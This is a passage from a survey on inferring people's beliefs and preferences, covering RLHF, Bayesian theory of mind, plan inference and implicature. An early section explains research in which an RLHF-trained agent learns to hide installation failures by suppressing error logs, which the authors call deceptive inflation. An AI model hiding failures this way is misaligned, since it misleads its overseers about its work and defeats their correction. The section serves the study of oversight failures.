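Bootstrapped return allows a person to be wrong about what will follow a clip, but it assumes she correctly saw what happened during it. People make mistakes about that too. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but they thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. Lang and Forré also cite work in which language models misled people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

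*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. Developers fit a reward function to people's choices between outputs, then train the system to score well on it. The people who choose often see little of what the system did. For example, a ChatGPT user can give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages the model read.

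Let *τ* be everything that happened, *G(τ)* its true value to the evaluator, and *O(τ)* the part that the evaluator sees. On seeing an observation *o*, the evaluator gives probability *B(τ | o)* to each thing that might have happened. The observation then looks as good as the average of those possibilities:

$$G_B(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, G(\tau)$$

The evaluator chooses between observations by the softmax rule, with these averages as the scores. Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it treats how good the behaviour looks, $G_B(O(\tau))$, as if it were how good the behaviour is, $G(\tau)$. With enough data, it favours whatever behaviour looks best.

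In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log, and the agent can add code that suppresses error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 10 to the evaluator, no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −8. An empty log could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried. If the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, an empty log looks worth −2, which is better than a visible error. If half of all attempts succeed, an agent that shows its errors is really worth 2.5 on average, and one that hides them is worth 1. The evaluator values them at 2.5 and 4, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors. The visible error looks better only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%.

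Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it, relative to a reference policy, if the evaluator overestimates the policy's results by more on average and also judges the policy to be better. In the numbers above, the average overestimate is 3 for the agent that hides errors and 0 for the one that shows them. The definition does not depend on the agent's intentions.

The other failure they name is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it. In their example, a successful installation normally leaves an empty log, but the agent can choose a setting that fills the log with detail the evaluator would rather not read. Suppose a quiet success is worth 10 and a noisy one 9. An evaluator who is only 80% sure that an empty log means success, and thinks the agent otherwise did nothing, values the empty log at 8, so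 training favours the noisy setting. More trust can be worse, because if the evaluator is confident enough that an empty log means success, training favours skipping the installation, which also leaves the log empty. In simulations, the agent switched between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted.

If what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees, then any policy that RLHF wrongly rates as optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF does not rate as optimal.

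This can happen even when the evaluator reasons well. A 25% chance of a hidden failure might be a sensible estimate for agents that rarely hide errors, but it is far too low once training has taught the agent to hide every error. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who reasoned perfectly and always knew the agent's exact policy would judge it correctly on average, but they consider this unrealistic.

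### What a learner gains by knowing the evaluator's beliefs

Suppose the learner knows *B*, so that it can tell what the evaluator thinks happened after each observation. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback may not be enough to recover *G*. The value functions that fit the feedback are exactly those of the form

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

where *c* is a constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best, and *G′* is a change in value that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every observation. *G′* must also be a change that some reward function could produce. If the only such *G′* is zero, the learner can recover the evaluator's values. The researchers call the set of possible changes the ambiguity.

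In the example with hidden errors, some ambiguity remains even when the learner knows exactly what the evaluator believes. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success. A value function that greatly overrates success with suppressed errors, and underrates ordinary success enough to keep the average the same, fits the feedback as well as the correct one. A learner that settled on this function would train the agent to hide errors. No such ambiguity remains in the example with the noisy log.

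Lang and colleagues simulated four cases, two for each example. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs produce only small errors in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity. With ambiguity, knowing the beliefs may not help, and they give an example in which some of the value functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would.

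Nobody could write down *B* for a realistic task, because people do not assign probabilities to everything an agent might have done. Lang and Forré suggest describing behaviour by a short list of features that matter to the evaluator. The true value of a behaviour is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes it. The evaluator's score uses the same weights, but applies them to the features the evaluator believes are present.

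They illustrate this with computer code that may contain a security vulnerability. If the evaluator misses the vulnerability in every sample, the scores give no information about how much the evaluator minds vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favours them fits as well as one that penalizes them. Adding one sample in which the evaluator notices the vulnerability solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives that sample −3, and gives 2 to a sample that is the same in every relevant way except that the vulnerability escaped notice. A learner with information about what the evaluator noticed can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 and correct the other score from 2 to −3. A learner that assumes the evaluator noticed everything would have to treat the difference in scores for equivalent code as noise.

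The learner still has to know what the evaluator noticed, but Lang and Forré prove that it can replace the true model of the evaluator's beliefs with a broader one, as long as the broader model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. A broader model may leave more ambiguity about the evaluator's values, but if it leaves none, the learner recovers the right values without knowing exactly what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain the concepts that people use. They present this as a preliminary idea, and their paper is entirely theoretical.

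### Learning the false belief first

A learner can also try to infer a person's beliefs from their actions. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watch someone perform tasks with known goals and find the beliefs about how the controls work that would make the person's actions nearly optimal. They then hold those beliefs fixed while inferring what the person wants in a new task. In Ana's case, the helper would work out what she thinks is in the boxes on days when it knows she wants coffee, then use that to interpret her requests on other days. This works only if her beliefs stay the same from day to day.

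Reddy and colleagues fit the beliefs using the same two equations for *Q* and *V* that economists use for decisions over time, but they fix the reward and let the transition probabilities vary. A single task is not enough, because if someone is always trying to reach the same square, the learner can explain all their actions by supposing that they think every button leads there. Tasks with different goals rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's actions in all of them.

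In one simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a user moved around a 7×7 grid with the buttons mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move them down. A standard method that assumed the user knew what the buttons did failed to learn accurate rewards. The same method succeeded when the researchers first inferred the user's beliefs about the buttons and supplied them to it. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than this two-step method, as one would expect from the identification problem.

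They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their actions made more sense for a slower game than for the real one. The researchers built an assistant that worked out where each command would have moved the spacecraft in the slower game, then chose the command that would come closest to that result in the real one. With its help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less.

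Players felt more in control with the assistant, even though it overrode their literal commands to the spacecraft. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their average agreement that their actions were carried out rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not a statistically significant difference.

This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that it had found a false belief. Slow reactions could also make someone play as if the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know how something works and still plan with a simplified version because planning with the full one is too hard. The experiment with people also did not test whether the method could discover what they wanted, since the assistant inferred only where they were trying to go next. In the tasks with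 continuous motion, the models of belief had at most seven adjustable numbers, far fewer than it would take to describe a person's beliefs about their work or health.

People sometimes correct their false beliefs, so a learner might wait for them to do so. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning which actions pay off. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero, it can learn which action is best for them but not how much they value the others. If the person also chooses by the softmax rule and their estimates approach the true rewards, the observer can infer the rewards themselves from how often the person chooses each action. Both results require the person to see the reward of each action they take. Ana would meet this condition if she drank what she was given each day and remembered which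 box it came from. The condition fails when someone never finds out that an agent hid a failed installation.

### Ratings, reward functions and simulated outcomes

Ze Gong and Yu Zhang (2020) propose a remedy for a different kind of feedback, in which a person rates a robot's paths instead of comparing them. According to Marklund and Van Roy, Gong and Zhang's model assumes that people rate a path by how far it departs from what they think would be optimal. A learner that assumes their beliefs are accurate can then infer the wrong reward function, as in the corridor example. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that bootstrapped return could also model ratings, but they do not test this.

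Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan, in *Expectation Alignment* (2024), apply the idea to people who write reward functions. A person writes a reward function with an expectation of how the system will respond to it, and that expectation may be wrong. Their method treats the function as evidence of what the person expected the system to do, and asks the person questions to narrow down the possibilities.

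*RLHS* (2025) tries to correct the evaluator's beliefs before collecting feedback. Someone who has just read a chatbot's advice about what to buy can judge only how good the advice sounds. The method therefore shows the evaluator a simulation of what might happen if a person followed the advice, then asks for a judgement. The learner doesn't have to model the evaluator's beliefs, but the simulated consequences must be realistic enough to be informative.

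Of these methods, only RLHS was designed for systems that talk to people, and its evaluators only judge what the system said. Marklund and Van Roy use comparisons, as do Lang and colleagues, whose evaluators read text logs but respond only by choosing between them. Lang and Forré use numerical scores, and Reddy and colleagues use button presses. None of these learners could use a remark such as "the grid wraps around, so go left", in which the person states the false belief along with the request.

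## Inferring beliefs and preferences from actions

In an example from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), Harold walks across campus to the library on a Sunday morning and finds the door locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly believes the library opens on Sundays. But he might instead think it is almost certainly closed, and need the book so badly that he tries anyway. That explanation would be more plausible if he came at midnight on a Saturday. If he were carrying a book due back the next day, he might know the library is closed and have come to use the drop box.

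A Bayesian theory of mind is a model that infers a person's beliefs and desires together by finding the combinations that best explain what the person does or says. "Desire" here roughly means an outcome preference, which the models represent with a reward function. Reddy and colleagues needed tasks with known goals to infer beliefs, but these models are designed to infer both beliefs and desires from a single walk. The original models used only movement, and researchers have since applied the idea to speech.

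### From what a person sees to what they do

Baker and his co-authors developed the model around a student who leaves his office to find lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. The far spot is behind a building and may hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

The model describes his situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, his available actions, what each action leads to, the reward it brings, and what he can observe from each place. "Partially observable" means he may not see the whole state, so he must plan using probabilities. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the current state and his action.

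The student sees whatever is in his line of sight and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. If he is standing at $x_t$ and observes $o_t$, the probability he gives to each arrangement of trucks *s* becomes

$$b_t(s) \propto P(o_t \mid x_t, s)\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

Suppose he at first gives a 60% chance to the Mexican truck being in the far spot, 30% to the Lebanese truck being there, and 10% to the spot being empty. These probabilities do not change while the building blocks his view, because he would see the same thing in all three cases. When he rounds the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, the probabilities of the other two cases fall to zero.

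He then chooses an action by its expected value under his current beliefs:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b_o)$$

Here $b_o$ is the belief he would hold after observing *o*, and *V* is the value of planning well from then on. Each step carries a small penalty, and only eating brings a reward. Walking round the building can still be worthwhile because he can choose a truck after seeing what is there. The second term captures this. The softmax choice rule turns these values into action probabilities.

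An observer runs this process in reverse. This is inverse planning, which means reasoning back from observed behaviour to the goals and beliefs under which it would be a sensible plan. For a single action, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give a formula that can be written as

$$P(b_0, b_1, r, o, s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, r)\; P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\; P(o \mid s)\; P(b_0, r, s)$$

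The model multiplies the probability of what the student sees, the probability of the belief he forms from it, the probability of the action he then takes, and the observer's prior over his initial belief, his rewards and the state of the world. For a whole walk, it repeats this calculation at every step. This produces a joint posterior, which gives a probability to each combination of belief and reward function.

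### What a detour reveals

Suppose the student is standing beside the Korean truck and the far spot is *k* steps away, with each step costing 1. He hopes to find the Mexican truck there and will come back to the Korean one if he doesn't. If the Mexican truck is there, he pays for *k* steps, and if not, he pays for 2*k* and eats the Korean food he could have had at the start. Writing $b_M$ for the probability he gives to the Mexican truck being there, looking is worth the walk when

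$$b_M\,(r_M - r_K + k) > 2k$$

Let *k* be 10. If he is certain that the Mexican truck is there, he has to value it above the Korean one by more than 10. If he thinks there is a 50% chance, the difference has to be more than 30, and if he thinks there is a 25% chance, more than 70.

Belief and preference trade off here, as they did in Ana's requests, but the detour sets a minimum for each. However confident the student was, he must like Mexican food more than Korean by at least 10. He must also have thought he had a reasonable chance of finding it. In 2011, Baker and colleagues limited rewards to values between −20 and 100, in steps of 20. With those limits, a student who turns back from the Lebanese truck to the Korean one can prefer Mexican to Korean by at most 100, so he must have put the chance above 18%. A longer walk would require a stronger preference or more confidence. Since the softmax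 rule allows for occasional poor choices, explanations that fall below these minimums are possible but unlikely.

Before he rounds the corner, he might be hoping for either the Lebanese truck or the Mexican one. If he sees the Lebanese truck and walks back to the Korean one, he was probably hoping for the Mexican truck, which is not on campus. If the spot had been empty, turning back would not have shown which of the two he wanted.

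The impossibility result still holds, but these models get around it by assuming that the student gains only by eating, that each step takes him the same effort, that he notices what is in view and that he plans well. These assumptions rule out the explanation that he simply enjoys walking round buildings. The models also track his actions through a known change in what he can see, much as the helper did when Ana lifted the lid.

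### How well the model matches people

To test the model, Baker and his co-authors showed animations of such walks to people from a participant pool at MIT. The animations varied in where the student started, how the buildings were arranged, which path he took and whether one truck or two were present. Participants rated how much the student liked each truck on a seven-point scale. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and of simpler ones.

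| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Student never updates his beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 | not tested | not tested |
| Walking costs nothing | not tested | not tested | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues only | not tested | not tested | 0.62 | 0.77 |

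The figures are correlations, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The 2011 analysis covers 54 scenarios and the 2017 analysis 73. Both papers report 17 participants, six of them women, and exclude one man who misunderstood the instructions. The 2017 analysis is probably a fuller treatment of the same ratings, so it should not count as a replication.

The second row of the table shows results for the model that assumes the student's beliefs are accurate. It was bound to do badly on beliefs, since it gives the student only true ones. It also did worse on desires, which matters more for a system that learns preferences. The model assumes the student knows where every truck is, so it cannot explain why he would walk towards a truck that isn't there.

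The motion-cue model left out mental states and predicted people's ratings from how the student moved relative to each spot, using ten weights fitted to the data. It matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model, though its predictions fell mostly into two clusters. It was the worst of the four models at predicting desire ratings. The belief ratings alone would therefore be weak evidence that people reason as the full model describes.

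Beliefs were harder to predict than desires. Small changes in the layout affected people's belief ratings much more than their desire ratings, and the model predicted this difference. Baker and colleagues (2011) point out that when a woman reaches for a glass, the movement shows what she wants more directly than any movement shows what she believes is in the glass.

In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues in 2017 asked 176 people online to infer facts about the world from someone's behaviour. A man was looking for lunch among three food carts that participants could not see. They knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scenario, he saw the cart in the north, went to look in the west, then returned to the north. Most participants worked out that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan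 one was in the west, where he must have found it closed. The model's predictions correlated with participants' ratings at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for a version in which the man knows everything from the start. So an observer who knows what someone wants can use that person's actions to correct his own beliefs. The barman would need to do this if he were the one mistaken about the bottle.

These correlations measure agreement with the participants rather than accuracy, because the student was a shape on a screen and had no real beliefs to infer.

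### Priors and imperfect planners

A detour is as worthwhile for a student with moderate hopes and a mild preference as for one with faint hopes and a strong preference, so an observer needs a prior to choose between them. The 2017 model starts with roughly uniform priors over rewards and beliefs, which is reasonable for invented students, especially as the researchers shuffled the truck names in each scenario. A barman who is asked for petrol needs a much less uniform prior.

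The inference also depends on how well the observer thinks people plan. In five of the 78 food-truck scenarios, a student took the longer way around a building even though a shorter way was better whatever he believed or wanted. These scenarios produced most of the model's largest errors in 2011, and the 2017 analysis left them out. The fit reported in 2017 therefore applies only to walks that a sensible planner might take.

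Evans and colleagues built some kinds of poor planning into the model. Their simulated people can hold false beliefs and can also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward *r* at a delay of *d* is worth

$$\frac{r}{1 + \kappa d}$$

where *κ* measures impatience. Suppose *κ* is 1, a burger is worth 7 and a salad 10, and the student will pass the burger truck three minutes before he reaches the salad truck. When the burger is ten minutes away, it is worth 0.64 to him and the salad 0.71, so he sets out for the salad. When he reaches the burger truck, the burger is worth 7 and the salad only 2.5, so he stops for the burger.

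A model that assumed consistent planning would probably infer that he prefers burgers. A broader model can also allow for the possibility that he gave in to temptation, or that he had come to believe the salad truck was closed. Each explanation becomes more or less probable depending on how well it predicts everything he did. If there was an identical burger truck nearer his office in the other direction, a steady preference for burgers would not explain his choice well, since he could have had one sooner. He may have been tempted, or he may not have known about the nearer truck.

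Evans and colleagues also gave human participants the same choices to interpret. Like the model, the participants attributed some of the choices to systematic departures from good planning, and the results suggest they allowed for these when judging preferences. This is evidence about how people interpret one another, but it doesn't show that their interpretations are correct. Including more biases in the model also lets more explanations fit the same behaviour, so the inferred preferences depend more on the priors.

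Considering so many explanations takes a lot of computation. With seven possible values for each of three trucks, the observer has to pair 343 reward functions with every candidate belief. With ten trucks, there would be more than 282 million reward functions. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, also object that researchers usually test these models on behaviour they have designed themselves, with parameters often chosen to match people's ratings. In 2017, for example, the best-fitting noise parameter *β* was 2.5 for the food trucks and 1.5 for the carts.

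Pöppel and Kopp asked people online to steer a figure through six mazes, each with four possible exits. In one condition, participants saw the whole maze and the single exit they had to reach. In another, they saw all four exits but could not tell which was which until one came into view. In a third, they were uncertain about the route. The researchers then compared how well different models predicted the participants' moves.

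A full model that considered every kind of uncertainty at once soon required too much computation to solve exactly, and it was not necessarily accurate. Pöppel and Kopp predicted people's moves more accurately, and with less computation, by switching between simpler models that each made a different assumption about what the person knew. They changed models only when the current one stopped working well. A helper could similarly start by assuming that someone's beliefs are accurate, and drop that assumption when the person's behaviour stops making sense.

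Such a helper would be slow to notice a mistake that led to ordinary behaviour, such as Ana's request after a swap she has not heard about. Pöppel and Kopp argue that, in their mazes, a model can predict a person's moves only if it gets their mental state roughly right, because different mental states lead to very different moves. This is plausible when one person is exploring and another already knows the way, but it does not apply to Ana's requests.

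### When wishes affect beliefs

An observer who starts with uniform priors over every pair of belief and reward is also assuming that the two are unrelated:

$$P(b, r) = P(b)\,P(r)$$

Under this assumption, someone who loves Mexican food is no more likely than anyone else to expect the Mexican truck. Wishful thinking, the tendency to believe what one wants to be true, would break the assumption, and the prior would have to be $P(b \mid r)\,P(r)$.

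Suppose the student whose detour is ten steps prefers Mexican food to Korean by either 40 or 80, and believes the Mexican truck has either a 25% or a 50% chance of being there. The detour makes sense for every combination except the weaker preference with the lower chance. If all four combinations were equally likely beforehand, seeing him take the detour raises the probability that he has the stronger preference from 50% to 67%. The probability that he believes in the higher chance rises by the same amount.

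Suppose that wishful thinking gives 80% of the keen students high hopes, but only 20% of the others. The same detour then raises both probabilities to 83%. Wishful thinking makes a larger difference if the observer already knows that the student is keen. A keen student would make the detour whether his hopes were high or low, so the detour gives no further evidence about what he believed. The chance that he had high hopes is 50% without wishful thinking and 80% with it. A helper who ignored wishful thinking could therefore underestimate how often people are too optimistic about the things they most want.

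In *So good it has to be true*, first published in 2015, Daniel Hawthorne-Madell and Noah Goodman investigated whether people expect wishful thinking in others. Participants did expect others to overestimate the chances of events they wanted. They also learned more from someone who predicted an event while hoping it would not happen, which makes sense if they think hopes distort predictions. But the participants' own predictions in the task did not show this bias. An observer that copied people's intuitions might therefore see wishful thinking where there was none, so it has to estimate how strongly wishes affect beliefs from evidence about the people in question.

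### Learning to interpret behaviour from examples

Researchers can train a neural network on many examples of behaviour instead of specifying how people see, update their beliefs and plan. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict what simulated agents moving around small grids would do next. One part of the network summarised an agent's past behaviour, another summarised the current episode, and a third used both summaries to make the prediction.

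Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave the network a version of a false-belief task, in which a participant must predict, interpret or help someone who is wrong about a fact the participant knows. An agent saw its favourite object but had to go elsewhere before returning for it. While it was away, the objects sometimes swapped places. The network's input included every swap, but it predicted that an agent too far away to see the swap would still head back to the old location. It made the same kind of prediction even when its training examples contained no swaps.

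At this stage the network predicted only behaviour and could not report what an agent believed. To get explicit beliefs, the researchers trained the agents to state where they thought each object was, then trained the network to predict those statements. They acknowledged that this would probably not scale in its existing form, since it requires access to other people's beliefs during training. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites Julian Jara-Ettinger's observation that the network needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby learning this way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

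*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned network with explicit beliefs and desires. Simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places, such as cafés and classrooms. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. The network estimates each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, then uses only these estimates and the current walk to predict the destination. Researchers can therefore change an estimated belief and see how the prediction changes.

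Halfway through a walk, the network's top prediction of the destination was right 36% of the time, compared with 35% for a Bayesian model with a built-in account of how pedestrians choose their routes. By the end of the walk, the network was right only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the Bayesian model.

The network was much worse at finding false beliefs. It correctly judged whether a pedestrian believed a place was open in 76% of cases, but always answering "open" would have been correct in at least 79%. Doering and colleagues therefore rely on the F1 score, which combines the share of the network's "closed" answers that were correct with the share of believed closures it found. The network's F1 score was 33%, while a perfect score is 100% and always answering "open" would score zero. When they removed the part that estimated beliefs and retrained the network, its accuracy at predicting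 destinations changed by less than one percentage point. Good predictions of behaviour are therefore poor evidence that a model has inferred what someone believes.

The network infers false beliefs mainly by comparing a pedestrian's long-term habits with their recent walks. If someone who often visited a café has stopped going, they may believe that it has closed. This works in the simulation because the pedestrians' preferences never change. A real person might have stopped going because they no longer liked the café.

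## Inferring beliefs and preferences from requests and statements

A request is an action, so a listener can interpret it much as an observer interprets a walk across campus, but it usually reveals less. The student who went to look for the Mexican truck had to make an effort, so he must have wanted Mexican food enough to make it. Ana can say "the left box" as easily as "the right box", so her choice of words doesn't show how strong her preference is. The listener has to rely more on what Ana has seen and on anything else she says.

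### Ana's request after a swap

Suppose the helper saw someone swap the boxes while Ana was out, so the coffee is now on the right. Ana is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and the helper thinks there is a 90% chance that she missed the swap. 95% of the time, she names the box she believes holds the drink she wants, and otherwise she names the other one by accident. She asks for the left box.

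The table applies Bayes' rule to the four combinations of preference and belief. The four products add up to 0.5, and the last column shows each product divided by that total.

| Ana wants | The swap | Probability beforehand | Chance of "the left box" | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Missed it | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 | 0.855 |
| Coffee | Knows about it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
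| Tea | Missed it | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| Tea | Knows about it | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.095 |

The probability that Ana wants coffee is therefore 0.855 + 0.005, or 0.86. A helper that assumed her beliefs were accurate would consider only the rows in which she knows about the swap, so it would put the probability that she wants coffee at 0.05 and be nearly certain that she wants tea.

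The two helpers differ only in the probability *m* that Ana missed the swap. Since she is equally likely to want either drink,

$$P(\text{coffee} \mid \text{left}) = 0.95\,m + 0.05\,(1-m) = 0.05 + 0.9\,m$$

The answer is about 0.28 if *m* is 25% and 0.95 if *m* is 100%. At 50%, the request gives the helper no information about which drink she wants. The helper can interpret her request only because it has independent evidence about what she knows, such as having seen her leave the room.

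Ana's habits also matter. If she chose tea nine days out of ten, the probability that she wants coffee would be 0.41, because the helper would have to weigh the chance that she made an unusual choice of drink against the chance that she knew something unusual.

The request leaves the probability that Ana missed the swap at 90%, but it links her belief to her preference. If the helper later learns that she wants tea, the probability that she knew about the swap rises from 10% to 68%.

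A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the problem with the accurate-belief assumption. Suppose swaps happen on one day in twenty, the helper always sees them, and Ana is right about the boxes on all other days. A helper that guesses her drink from her request would be right on 91% of days with the assumption and 95% without it. On days with a swap, it would be right 14% of the time with the assumption and 86% without it.

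A helper that gives Ana whatever she asks for would hand her the left box. A helper that assumes she knows about the swap would do the same, but it might also bring her tea the next day without asking.

### What Ana's other words add

Ana might add "I'd like coffee" or "I think the coffee's on the left". Suppose each kind of remark is accurate 95% of the time, and a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. The helper can then multiply the probability of each combination by the probability of the remark given that combination, and rescale as before.

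| What Ana says | Wants coffee | Missed the swap | Wants coffee, if the helper assumes she knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The left box" | 86% | 90% | 5% |
| The same, and "I think the coffee's on the left" | 94% | 99% | 5% |
| The same, and "I'd like coffee" | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| All three | over 99% | over 99% | 50% |

When the speaker says "I'd like coffee," the helper learns of her mistake as well as her preference, because someone who wanted coffee and knew about the swap would hardly ever ask for the left box. The helper learns less about her preference from her statement about where the coffee is. Even if the helper were certain that she had missed the swap, the probability that she wants coffee could be at most 95%, because she might have named the wrong box by accident.

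The helper that assumes she knows about the swap cannot reconcile the two remarks, so it has to treat her statement about the coffee as a slip. When she asks for the left box and says that she would like coffee, it also has to treat one of those as a slip, but it cannot tell which.

People often give this kind of information as a reason, as in "the left box, because I want coffee". The listener learns from the reason what the speaker wants and how the speaker thinks the request will achieve it. A listener who knows the facts can then check whether it will.

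### Plans that would not work

By the 1980s, researchers writing question-answering programs were dealing with misinformed requests. People who ask how to do something usually have a further aim, so these programs were designed to infer the plan behind each question. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, objected that existing programs were built on the assumption that the questioner and the program had the same beliefs about what actions do. Because of that assumption, the programs could not give useful answers when the questioner's plan would not work.

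One of her examples is a rule from an early program by James Allen. If a person wants some condition to hold, the program may infer that they want to do something that requires it. The rule doesn't specify whether the person or the program believes that the action requires the condition. If only the program believes it, the person may have no such plan, and if only the person believes it, the program needs some way to find that out. Allen's program used a single set of facts about actions for both its own beliefs and the person's.

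Pollack treats a plan as a state of mind. To have a plan, a person must believe that they can carry out each step and that the steps together will achieve the goal. They must also intend to take the steps as a way of achieving it, and both believe and intend that each step plays a part. None of these beliefs has to be true. If a woman plans to phone the hospital to find out how her friend Kathy is doing, she has a plan even if Kathy has already gone home.

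In Pollack's main example, a computer user wants to stop Tom from reading his mail file, and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty members can read it. He may wrongly believe that the system allows this setting. Pollack calls a step "unexecutable" if the person cannot take it, and a helpful answer would suggest another way to keep Tom out. Or the user may wrongly believe that the setting would keep Tom out. Pollack calls a plan with this fault "ill-formed".

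Suppose the setting is available, but Tom is the system manager and file permissions don't apply to system managers. The user may know Tom's job but not the exception, or the reverse. To give a useful answer, the program has to work out which fact he is missing.

Pollack does this by attributing a more general belief to the user, written CGEN(*a*, *b*, *C*), which means that actions of type *a* bring about actions of type *b* whenever condition *C* holds. The program believes that restricting a file to a group keeps out anyone who is neither in the group nor the system manager. One inference rule attributes the same belief to the user, along with the belief that Tom meets both conditions, so the user is wrong about Tom's job. Another rule attributes a version of the belief that lacks one of the conditions, so the user is wrong about how permissions work.

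Sometimes the listener can't find a belief that would explain the question. Someone might say they want to talk to Kathy, so they need to know how to stand on their head. Pollack calls this question incoherent because the listener can't see why the person thinks a headstand would help. A listener could correct a mistaken belief about where Kathy is, but the natural response to the headstand question is confusion.

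This distinction usefully limits which false beliefs can explain a request. A learner that could attribute any false belief to anyone could interpret any request as an attempt to get anything. Pollack's rules mainly allow beliefs close to the program's own, though she also suggests adding common misconceptions. A Bayesian learner can do something similar by giving most of its prior probability to mistakes that people have some reason to make, in line with Lewis's version of charity.

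Pollack implemented the model in SPIRIT, a program that answered questions about computer mail. It was a demonstration that covered only a few examples and assumed its own beliefs were complete and correct. In the file example, the user states his goal, so the program has to infer only his beliefs and does not have to decide between an odd preference and a mistake. If a user gives no goal, the program has to find one that would be reasonable in the circumstances, and Pollack's rules do not assign probabilities to the possible goals. Her doctoral thesis, *Inferring Domain Plans in Question-Answering*, describes the model in more detail.

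A listener who relies on what people say about their beliefs must also distinguish a mistake from a lie or a joke. Suppose Ana says the coffee is on the left, and the helper knows it is on the right. If she was out of the room during the swap, she is probably mistaken. If she watched the swap, she may be trying to mislead the helper. If she watched it and knows that the helper saw her watching, she cannot expect the helper to believe her, so she is more likely to be joking. The helper therefore needs to estimate both what Ana knows and what she thinks the helper knows about her.

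### Allowing for what a speaker knows

Listeners also interpret a sentence in light of what the speaker has had a chance to find out. If Laura has opened all three letters and says that some contain cheques, people usually conclude that at least one does not, since she could otherwise have said "all". If she has opened only two, she may have avoided "all" because she didn't know about the third.

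Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, modelled this with the same softmax choice rule that describes noisy requests. Their speaker wants to inform the listener, so the value of a sentence *u* depends on how much probability a listener who took it literally would give to the true state *s*:

$$P(u \mid o) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,\ln P_{\text{lit}}(s \mid u)\Big)$$

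Here *o* is what the speaker has observed and *P(s | o)* is what she believes as a result. The listener knows how many letters she has opened but not what she found in them, so the listener averages over the possible observations and then applies Bayes' rule.

Suppose *β* is 1 and the number of letters containing cheques is equally likely to be one, two or three. If Laura has opened all three letters and all contain cheques, "all" leaves a literal listener with one possibility and "some" leaves three. Under the softmax rule, she would say "some" only 25% of the time. If only one or two letters contain cheques, "all" is false, so she would always say "some". When she says "some", the probability that all three contain cheques is therefore 0.25 divided by 2.25, or 11%. If she has opened only two letters, she can never be sure that "all" is true, and the same calculation gives a probability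 of about 38%.

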